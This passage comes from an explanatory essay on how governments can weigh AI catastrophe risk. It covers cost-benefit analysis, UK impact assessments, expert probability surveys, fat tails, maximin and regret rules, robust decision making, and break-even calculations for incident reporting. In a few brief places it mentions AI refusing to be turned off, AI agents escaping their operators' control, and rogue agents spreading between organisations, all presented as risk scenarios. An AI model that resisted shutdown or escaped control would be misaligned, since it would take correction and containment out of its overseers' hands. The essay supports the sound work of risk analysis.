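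Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different combinations of assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities that a given level of spending is correct. For example, he made every risk between 0% and 2% equally likely.

The effect of spending is probably the weakest input, because no country has spent anything near 1% of its GDP on making AI safe. In the UK, that would be about £29 billion a year, compared with the £115 million that the government announced in September 2026 for its two AI programmes. A shortage of researchers might limit what the money could achieve, and some of the research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Jones also treats society as a single decision-maker, but the UK alone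 could not achieve the model's reduction in risk, because companies in other countries build most of the leading systems.

Jones told Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right amount to spend was (Gilson, 2026). His conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he tried is easier to defend than the 15.8% figure.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similarly large figure. Even with a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for the whole of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the calculation assumes that the payments would guarantee a good outcome, so it gives the value of a complete solution. A government could reasonably spend much less if no such solution is available.

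### Whose losses count?

Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. They object to the argument, made by some philosophers, that preventing extinction matters mainly because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. That argument, they say, would require governments to reduce the risk even if this demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which voters in a democracy would not accept.

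If a life is worth $10 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Cutting the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.3 trillion, so a programme that did this for $400 billion would easily pass a cost-benefit test. If the same programme cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth $330 billion and would fail. The programme can be justified without counting future generations, but justifying it requires knowing whether its effect is nearer to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

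The calculation changes again if the policy would slow AI down, because C then includes the growth and medical advances that people would lose. Risk registers leave out these lost benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for AI that greatly raised economic growth. If people gain as much from every doubling of their income, however rich they already are, the answer is 33%. If each doubling matters less as they get richer, the answer drops to 2% or less. But it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because avoiding death from cancer benefits a person far more than buying another television. The acceptable risk therefore varies more than tenfold with assumptions about the benefits, apart from any uncertainty about the actual risk.

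### What officials do in practice

UK departments publish cost-benefit analyses, called impact assessments, of new regulations. DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares doing nothing with three ways of regulating AI. Its net present value is total discounted benefits minus total discounted costs over ten years.

| Option | Costs | Benefits in pounds | Net present value | Reduced AI risks and harms |
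|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | £203m | £36m | −£168m | "Low" |
| 2. Existing regulators have a duty to consider the principles, with central support | £387m | £36m | −£351m | "Medium" |
| 3. A new AI regulator with binding rules | £7,567m | £57m | −£7,510m | "High" |

The only benefit with a value in pounds is extra demand for AI products, which officials expected if people trusted AI more. The reduction in harm has only a one-word rating. Officials also described two ways a future AI as capable as a person could pose an existential risk by causing a disaster: somebody could program it to do something devastating, or it could pursue a useful goal by destructive means, perhaps refusing to be turned off. They called it "prudent and sensible" to prepare, but did not estimate the risk's probability or cost.

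A lack of evidence does not fully explain this omission, because officials used weak evidence elsewhere. To value the extra demand, they assumed that option 2 would raise public trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They multiplied this by a figure from research on online shopping to get £2.7 million in extra profits for 2023. Some of the largest costs depended on estimates, such as the share of AI companies that would change what they do, for which officials recorded that there was "no evidence to support this estimate". They also used a study that estimated the cost of workplace discrimination at £127 billion. In their example, if AI caused 1% of that discrimination and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million.

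The same method would have worked for a catastrophe, with equally rough numbers. Suppose officials had assumed that option 3 would cut the chance of an AI disaster killing a million people in the UK by one percentage point over ten years. At £2 million a life, the benefit would have been £20 billion before discounting, easily more than the cost. With a cut of 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would have been £2 billion, and option 3 would still have made a loss. If officials had shown both results, ministers would have seen that their choice depended on how much option 3 reduced the risk.

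DSIT preferred option 2, although option 1 had a better net present value and doing nothing would have cost nothing. It based this choice on its judgement that option 2 best served its aims of growth, public trust and international leadership.

Two years later officials had the same difficulty with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) estimates that covering the managed service companies would cost £796 million over ten years, and better incident reporting £201 million. It gives no total for the benefits. Officials could not estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent, partly because they had never established how many the existing 2018 rules had prevented. They listed effects on national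 security but did not put a value on them.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks impact assessments, had reviewed an earlier version. RPC's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) records a net present value of −£1,201 million but rates the analysis fit for purpose. In place of the missing benefit estimates, the committee accepted case studies and a calculation of how many attacks the bill would have to prevent to cover its costs.

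Officials had figures for L. The assessment uses an average cost of £194,729 for a significant attack on a business. A government-published KPMG study puts the cost of a week of disruption to the railways at £1.8 billion, according to techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites an official estimate that an attack on critical infrastructure could add over £30 billion to government borrowing, although borrowing is not the same as the total loss to society. Officials lacked a figure for p₀ − p₁, the effect of the policy on the probability, and a reasonable worst case would not have supplied it.

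### What experts think the probabilities are

For AI, even p₀ is disputed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports one of the largest recent attempts to estimate it. In late 2025, 272 international experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of AI risk. These range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

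The experts saw a more than 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 risks if the world carried on as usual. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the study's own summary, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A 10% chance of catastrophe would then mean an expected loss of $10 billion at the financial threshold but $1 trillion at the threshold for deaths. An analyst could not use the 10% without knowing which kind of loss the experts had in mind.

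The 18 risks also can't be added up, because they overlap. One cyber attack, for example, could count as misuse, a dangerous capability and a security failure. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 2030 would be 85%. People who agree to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

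According to MIT Sloan, the experts assessed each risk under two scenarios, and the chances of catastrophe were far above the levels that safety standards usually allow. The two scenarios could supply p₀ and p₁ in the formula, but the second is useful only if it describes a specific policy whose cost someone can estimate.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Participants had months to exchange arguments, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

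The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ enough to change whether Jones's model supports any spending. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, and optimal spending in the model would be about 5% of GDP a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, and optimal spending would be zero. The result also depends on when people expect the danger. If the superforecasters thought that all of their 0.38% would fall within the next ten years, optimal spending would again be about 5% of GDP a year.

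### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough to an AI catastrophe has happened. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they see no reason why a government should impose costs on people because of a judgement that those people can reasonably reject.

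A forecaster's good record does not solve the problem, they argue, because forecasters earn their records on ordinary questions with quick answers. Very unlikely events hardly affect these records. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.0001, and one who says 0.01% receives practically none. The first estimate is a hundred times the second, but hundreds of such questions could pass before the difference showed in their scores. Someone can therefore be excellent at predicting elections while greatly overestimating or underestimating the chance of a disaster.

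The standard reply from decision theory is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a £1 billion programme would halve the chance of a disaster costing £2 trillion. If ministers care only about expected losses, turning the programme down makes sense only if they think the chance is below 0.1%. Leaving the number out of the documents makes that judgement harder to challenge. The 2023 impact assessment is an example, because a reader who adds up its monetary figures is in effect counting the cost of the catastrophe as zero.

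The reply is right that nobody can avoid making a judgement, but a decision doesn't necessarily reveal how likely ministers think the risk is. They might turn down the programme because they doubt that it would halve the risk. People can also have sensible preferences that no single probability explains. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although the second cannot have both fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black balls. And even if a decision does imply a probability of 0.1%, that is no evidence that 0.1% is correct.

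Another reply is that a risk can be high even when the estimates of it are unreliable. An analyst who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.01% and 10% gets an average of about 5%, so doubt about the numbers is not a reason to ignore the danger. But if the analyst gives the higher estimate a weight of only 1%, the average is about 0.1%. The result depends almost entirely on how far the analyst trusts the most worried experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not want this kind of judgement hidden behind a number.

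The argument against assigning probabilities to AI risk is strongest when the probability is the median of a survey, put into a formula to set a budget. It is weaker for the parts of the problem that officials can study, such as how often AI agents escape their operators' control. The UK already assigns probabilities to terrorist attacks, which also depend on human choices and have no settled theory.

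### When the worst losses dominate everything

A cost-benefit analysis might not produce a usable answer even with a correct probability for each outcome. The economist Martin Weitzman described this problem for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Whether the problem arises depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse.

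Suppose a loss of £1 billion has a probability of 10%, and each loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. The first adds £100 million to the expected loss, the next £10 million and the next £1 million, so the total soon stops growing. This is a "thin" tail. Now suppose that each loss ten times as large is only five times less likely:

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
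|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 10% | £100 million |
| £10 billion | 2% | £200 million |
| £100 billion | 0.4% | £400 million |
| £1 trillion | 0.08% | £800 million |
| £10 trillion | 0.016% | £1.6 billion |
| £100 trillion | 0.0032% | £3.2 billion |

With this "fat" tail, each row adds twice as much to the expected loss as the row before it, so the total would be infinite if the table continued for ever.

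Weitzman showed that ignorance can create a fat tail. Even if the true probabilities have a thin tail, an analyst with few observations doesn't know how widely outcomes vary and has to allow for them varying a great deal. He combined this with the common economic assumption that the harm from losing a pound grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, the fat tail and this assumption imply that society should give up almost everything it has today to avoid a small chance of ruin. Few people would accept that conclusion, so economists call the result the "dismal theorem". There is even less of a record for AI than for the climate, so the argument about ignorance applies to AI at least as strongly.

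The main answer, from William Nordhaus and other economists, is that losses must have an upper limit. People cross roads and drive cars, which shows that they do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, and no country spends most of its income on looking for asteroids. With such a limit, the expected loss is finite. Jones's model has one, because the most anyone in it can lose is their life, which is valued at about 180 years of consumption.

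Weitzman accepted that a limit was necessary but pointed out that the answer could then depend heavily on where the analyst set it. In the table above, the total is £6.3 billion if the worst possible loss is £100 trillion, and £3.1 billion if it is £10 trillion. No data can settle which limit is right, because it depends partly on what people value. The limit is high but finite if the analyst counts only people alive today, but also counting everybody who might live in the next million years raises it so much that even a tiny risk would justify enormous sacrifices, the conclusion Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid.

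## Which method copes better with uncertainty about AI?

The difference between the two methods is easier to see with an invented risk. Suppose AI agents could cause one of three incidents in the next five years, and assume at first that officials know the probability of each. The last column shows what happens if the largest incident is actually ten times as likely as they thought.

| Loss from the incident | Probability | Expected loss | Expected loss if the largest incident has a 0.5% chance |
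|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 10% | £0.1 billion | £0.1 billion |
| £30 billion | 1% | £0.3 billion | £0.3 billion |
| £1,000 billion | 0.05% | £0.5 billion | £5 billion |
| Total | | £0.9 billion | £5.4 billion |

More than half of the £0.9 billion comes from an incident with a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening over five years. A risk owner would probably choose the £30 billion incident as the reasonable worst case and leave out the larger one as a highly unlikely extreme. Under the older internal guide, the owner would not have to leave it out, because its chance is about 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the guide's usual minimum for entry to the list.

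If new evidence raises the chance of the largest incident to 0.5%, the expected loss grows sixfold. The register entry stays the same unless the owner decides that the £1,000 billion loss has become plausible, in which case the scenario becomes 33 times as costly. The matrix would then misleadingly show a lower risk. Both losses get the top economic score of 5, but the likelihood score falls from 3 (for a 1.05% chance of losing at least £30 billion) to 2 (for a 0.5% chance of losing £1,000 billion).

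A hospital manager can plan for the £30 billion incident without knowing exactly how likely it is, but a minister deciding whether to spend £500 million on preventing it needs to know the probability. If the probability is 1%, preventing the whole loss would save £300 million on average, which is less than the £500 million spent.

### Both methods use probabilities

Scenario planning in the UK register relies on judgements about probability at two stages. A risk owner who excludes "highly unlikely extremes" has judged their probability, even without writing down a number. The owner then estimates the percentage chance that the chosen scenario will occur, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, makes a similar point in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) about precautionary rules that consider only "realistic" threats.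 He argues that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign it at least some probability.

A register can use much rougher probabilities, though. If the chance of the £1,000 billion incident is 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the expected loss rises from £0.9 billion to £1.4 billion, but the owner would probably exclude the incident either way. Small errors in probability therefore affect a scenario less than an expected loss, as long as they don't move an outcome across the line between plausible and implausible.

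People can easily misplace that line when the numbers are tiny. The internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. An owner who followed the printed percentage would keep scenarios a hundred times less likely than the guide intended.

### Benefits and manipulation

The internal guide also says that the national assessment leaves out the opportunities a risk might present. This makes sense for floods, which bring few, but AI may bring very large ones. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should judge AI by its net benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He describes four futures between radical abundance and human extinction. In such futures, many incidents, each well short of a national catastrophe, could add up to very large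 losses.

A reasonable worst-case scenario would miss the combined damage of many smaller incidents. A hundred incidents costing £300 million each do as much damage as one costing £30 billion, but none of them would be the worst case. Jackson also thinks a country that copes well with AI incidents could eventually gain more from AI than one that adopted it first. If he is right, spending on resilience could increase the benefits of AI as well as reduce its harms.

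Cost-benefit analysis can include all of this, but each addition gives the analyst another uncertain number to adjust. Someone who opposes a safety rule can assume it would slow economic growth a little more, while a supporter can raise the estimated chance of the largest loss from 0.05% to 0.5%, and no data could show that either was wrong.

A department can manipulate a scenario by making it mild enough for its existing plans or frightening enough to win a larger budget. Outsiders may find it easier to challenge a story than a probability, since a nurse can say whether a ward could run on paper records for ten days. But they can only challenge what they see, and a register entry doesn't list every version the owner rejected, whereas a published calculation shows that the analyst used 0.05%. Publishing the rejected versions, with reasons, would make the register harder to manipulate.

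### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Under "Knightian uncertainty", people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. No single rule is best for choosing among the options that remain.

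Suppose the government has three options for the invented risk. It can do nothing, spend £2 billion on a response capability that halves the loss from any incident, or ban the AI agents, which would prevent every incident but give up £400 billion of benefits. The table shows the total cost of each option in billions of pounds.

| Option | No incident | £1 billion incident | £30 billion incident | £1,000 billion incident |
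|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Response capability | 2 | 2.5 | 17 | 502 |
| Ban | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Each option is the cheapest in at least one column, so the government can't discard any of them. Three common rules then lead to three different choices:

- **Lowest expected cost.** With the original probabilities, doing nothing costs £0.9 billion on average and the response capability £2.45 billion, so the government should do nothing. If the largest incident has a 0.5% chance, the capability is better, at £4.7 billion compared with £5.4 billion.
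- **Maximin.** The government compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. The ban wins, because it never costs more than £400 billion.
- **Minimax regret.** "Regret" is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. The capability's largest regret is £102 billion, if the £1,000 billion incident happens and a ban would have been cheaper. The ban's largest regret is £400 billion, if nothing happens, and that of doing nothing is £600 billion. The government should therefore choose the capability.

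People sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, but the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which discusses models of the climate and the economy, says maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. The example supports this, because under maximin the government pays £400 billion to be £102 billion better off in the worst case, and the £398 billion it could have saved if nothing happened doesn't count towards the decision.

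But minimax regret still depends on which outcomes are listed, so an official could change the recommendation by adding one extreme outcome, however unlikely. Adding a £10,000 billion incident, for example, would raise the capability's largest regret to about £4,600 billion, and this rule would also favour the ban. Neither rule can account for an outcome that nobody has thought to list.

Analysts can also use probabilities for some parts of a problem and regret for the rest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 models built from published research. The study uses expected values for uncertain quantities within each model, but doesn't assign probabilities to the models themselves. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. Analysts of AI risk could similarly estimate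 how quickly companies notice rogue agents, while treating rival views on whether advanced AI would resist human control as separate models.

### When maximin makes sense

Sunstein thinks maximin is defensible in limited circumstances. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the person choosing cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

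Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that meets all three conditions. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot.

Some economists object that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people have probabilities to work with. He accepts that it could have force if, for example, regulators knew the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%. He also accepts that complete ignorance about probabilities is rare in regulation.

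The second condition is the more serious difficulty for AI, because eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly even when they don't know the probabilities.

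In the example, the response capability improves the worst case by £498 billion compared with doing nothing, and costs £2 billion. Choosing a ban instead improves the worst case by a further £102 billion but costs another £398 billion. Judged by Sunstein's questions, the case for the capability is therefore much stronger than the case for the ban. In the hardest cases, where a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable even if some later prove unnecessary.

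### Can a worst case justify anything?

A common objection to worst-case reasoning is that every policy has a terrible worst case. Sunstein's 2002 Cato Institute article *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the precautionary principle therefore "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Allowing advanced AI could lead to a loss of control, but banning it could leave the world without a vaccine that AI would have helped develop in time for a deadly pandemic. People can therefore justify either policy by choosing which worst case to consider.

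Worst-case reasoning can also use up the whole budget. In his 2024 paper, Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for other hazards that were extremely bad and 90% likely.

The usual reply is that planners don't have to consider every scenario. Gardiner would count only credible threats, and the UK excludes highly unlikely extremes. If officials in the example remove the £1,000 billion incident from the table, the worst outcome becomes £30 billion for doing nothing, £17 billion for the capability and £400 billion for the ban. Officials who follow maximin would then choose the capability, and the ban would be by far the worst option.

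This reply works well against fanciful stories but settles much less about AI, because experts disagree about whether the extreme outcome is plausible. Whoever decides whether a 0.05% chance is plausible would in effect choose between a £2 billion programme and a £400 billion ban. A numerical limit that applied to every risk in the register would at least stop risk owners from drawing the line wherever it suited them. Officials could also require every scenario to explain, step by step, how the harm would happen, which would make it harder to dismiss a well-described danger merely because it sounded like science fiction.

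### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for comparing policies when people cannot agree on a forecast. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how analysts use computers to test a strategy against a very large number of plausible futures instead of trying to predict the right one. They look for the conditions in which the strategy fails, then change the strategy or watch for signs that those conditions are approaching.

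A small version of this is possible for the £2 billion response capability. Suppose analysts vary the chance of the £1,000 billion incident from 0.01% to 1% and the share of losses the capability prevents from 5% to 50%. The capability pays for itself if:

Share prevented × (£0.4 billion + chance of the largest incident × £1,000 billion) > £2 billion

If the capability prevents half of all losses, the largest incident must be at least 0.36% likely. If that incident is 1% likely, the capability must prevent at least 19% of losses. The analysts now know which two quantities matter and how large each has to be, without having predicted anything.

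As with Jones's simulations of AI spending, the results depend on the ranges the analysts chose. A thousand futures generated by one model can also share that model's mistakes, which is a reason to use several models. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) favours using several models and involving the people affected in the analysis.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies robust decision making to advanced AI. He thinks AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Even about 99% reliable prevention would be unlikely to contain every failure. He still thinks prevention has the highest expected value for existential risks and does not propose reducing it, but he asks where additional effort would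 do the most good.

He proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which builds on the idea of a risk register. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For instance, a hospital might rely on its cloud provider to restore service within six hours, while the provider planned to shut its servers down for three days.

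These organisations would have to disclose what they would do if a scenario happened, but would not have to agree on how likely it was. Mengesha expects some reluctance, because vague plans leave companies freer to bargain with regulators and competitors. He suggests rewarding good plans, for example with access to public computing power, and financially penalising organisations that fail to act when they said they would.

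### Break-even analysis and rough weights

Break-even analysis turns the usual calculation around. Instead of estimating a probability and working out whether a measure is worth its cost, officials work out how high the probability would have to be. For a £2 billion measure that completely removes the £1,000 billion loss:

£2 billion ÷ £1,000 billion = 0.2%

The measure fails if the chance of the loss is 0.05% and passes if it is 0.5%. Ministers who can't agree on a figure may still agree on whether the chance is above or below 0.2%. The threshold rises if the measure is less effective or more expensive. If it removed only a tenth of the danger for the same £2 billion, the threshold would be 2%. For a delay to AI development that cost £50 billion, the threshold would be 5%, even if the delay removed the danger completely.

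Sunstein points out that break-even analysis works only when the uncertainty is limited. In one of his examples, a cyber security rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it passes even at the lowest estimate. If the benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion, regulators would know the break-even point but not whether the benefits exceeded it. Published estimates for AI catastrophes differ by a factor of ten or more, so the method will settle only some decisions.

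Officials could also write several scenarios and give each a rough range of probabilities:

| Scenario | Range of probabilities | Range of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion incident | 5–20% | £0.05–0.2 billion |
| £30 billion incident | 0.3–3% | £0.09–0.9 billion |
| £1,000 billion incident | 0.01–1% | £0.1–10 billion |
| Total | | £0.24–11.1 billion |

A total this vague is no use for setting a precise budget, but it can still be used to rule some choices in or out. Across the whole range, a measure that would prevent half of the losses is worth buying at £100 million but not at £6 billion. The disagreement about probabilities matters only for prices in between, and nearly all of it concerns the largest incident.

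Giving every scenario the same weight would be simpler but isn't neutral. If officials treated the three incidents and "no incident" as equally likely, the expected loss would be about £258 billion. Sunstein calls this kind of assumption arbitrary, because not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal.

### An example: reporting AI incidents

These methods can help officials judge whether reporting AI incidents should be compulsory. The American think tank CNAS (2025) names incident response as one of the key capacities the US government needs for AI. It warns that voluntary information-sharing by AI companies will probably not be enough as they have more to lose from openness. Suppose the UK makes reporting compulsory and sets up a team to analyse the reports and coordinate the response, at a hypothetical cost of £100 million over five years.

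The £30 billion scenario would help officials design the team. They could use it to estimate how many organisations would call on the first day, which AI companies would have to answer at night, and who could order a hospital to disconnect its systems. It would not show whether the team was worth £100 million. For that, officials can calculate what share of the expected losses it would have to prevent:

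| Chance of the £1,000 billion incident | Expected loss | Share the measure must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | £0.4 billion | 25% |
| 0.05% | £0.9 billion | 11% |
| 0.5% | £5.4 billion | 2% |

A minister who considers the largest incident impossible could still support the measure if early warnings would prevent a quarter of the other losses. That seems achievable if most of the damage comes from agents spreading unnoticed, but less so if the organisations that report are the ones that have already stopped them. A minister who gives the largest incident a 0.5% chance needs the measure to prevent only 2% of all losses. But nearly all of those losses come from the largest incident, so the minister should ask whether a reporting duty would help prevent it.

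For a measure this cheap, officials can therefore decide largely on the basis of a scenario and a rough break-even calculation. For the £50 billion delay, they would have to estimate the chance of disaster, even if the estimate was poor, because no scenario, however detailed, could show whether that chance was above 5%.

Reports of small incidents could also improve later estimates. Suppose officials think the true chance of the £1,000 billion incident is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.5%, and are considering the £2 billion measure that would prevent it. If they buy it now, the average net benefit is £0.75 billion. If they could first learn the true chance, they would buy it only at 0.5%, and the average net benefit would rise to £1.5 billion, so the information would be worth £750 million. Reports could never reveal the true chance exactly, but even a seventh of that value would pay for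 the reporting scheme.

Officials should then test the scheme against different versions of an incident. In one, a company delays its report because it fears a fine. In another, thousands of trivial reports hide the important one. Mengesha warns that badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, or miss signals, which lets harm build up. In a third version, the agents spread to hundreds of organisations within an hour, and a report due within 24 hours comes too late to contain them. Automatic alerts might help, but they would add to the £100 million cost, and officials would need to repeat the break-even calculation.
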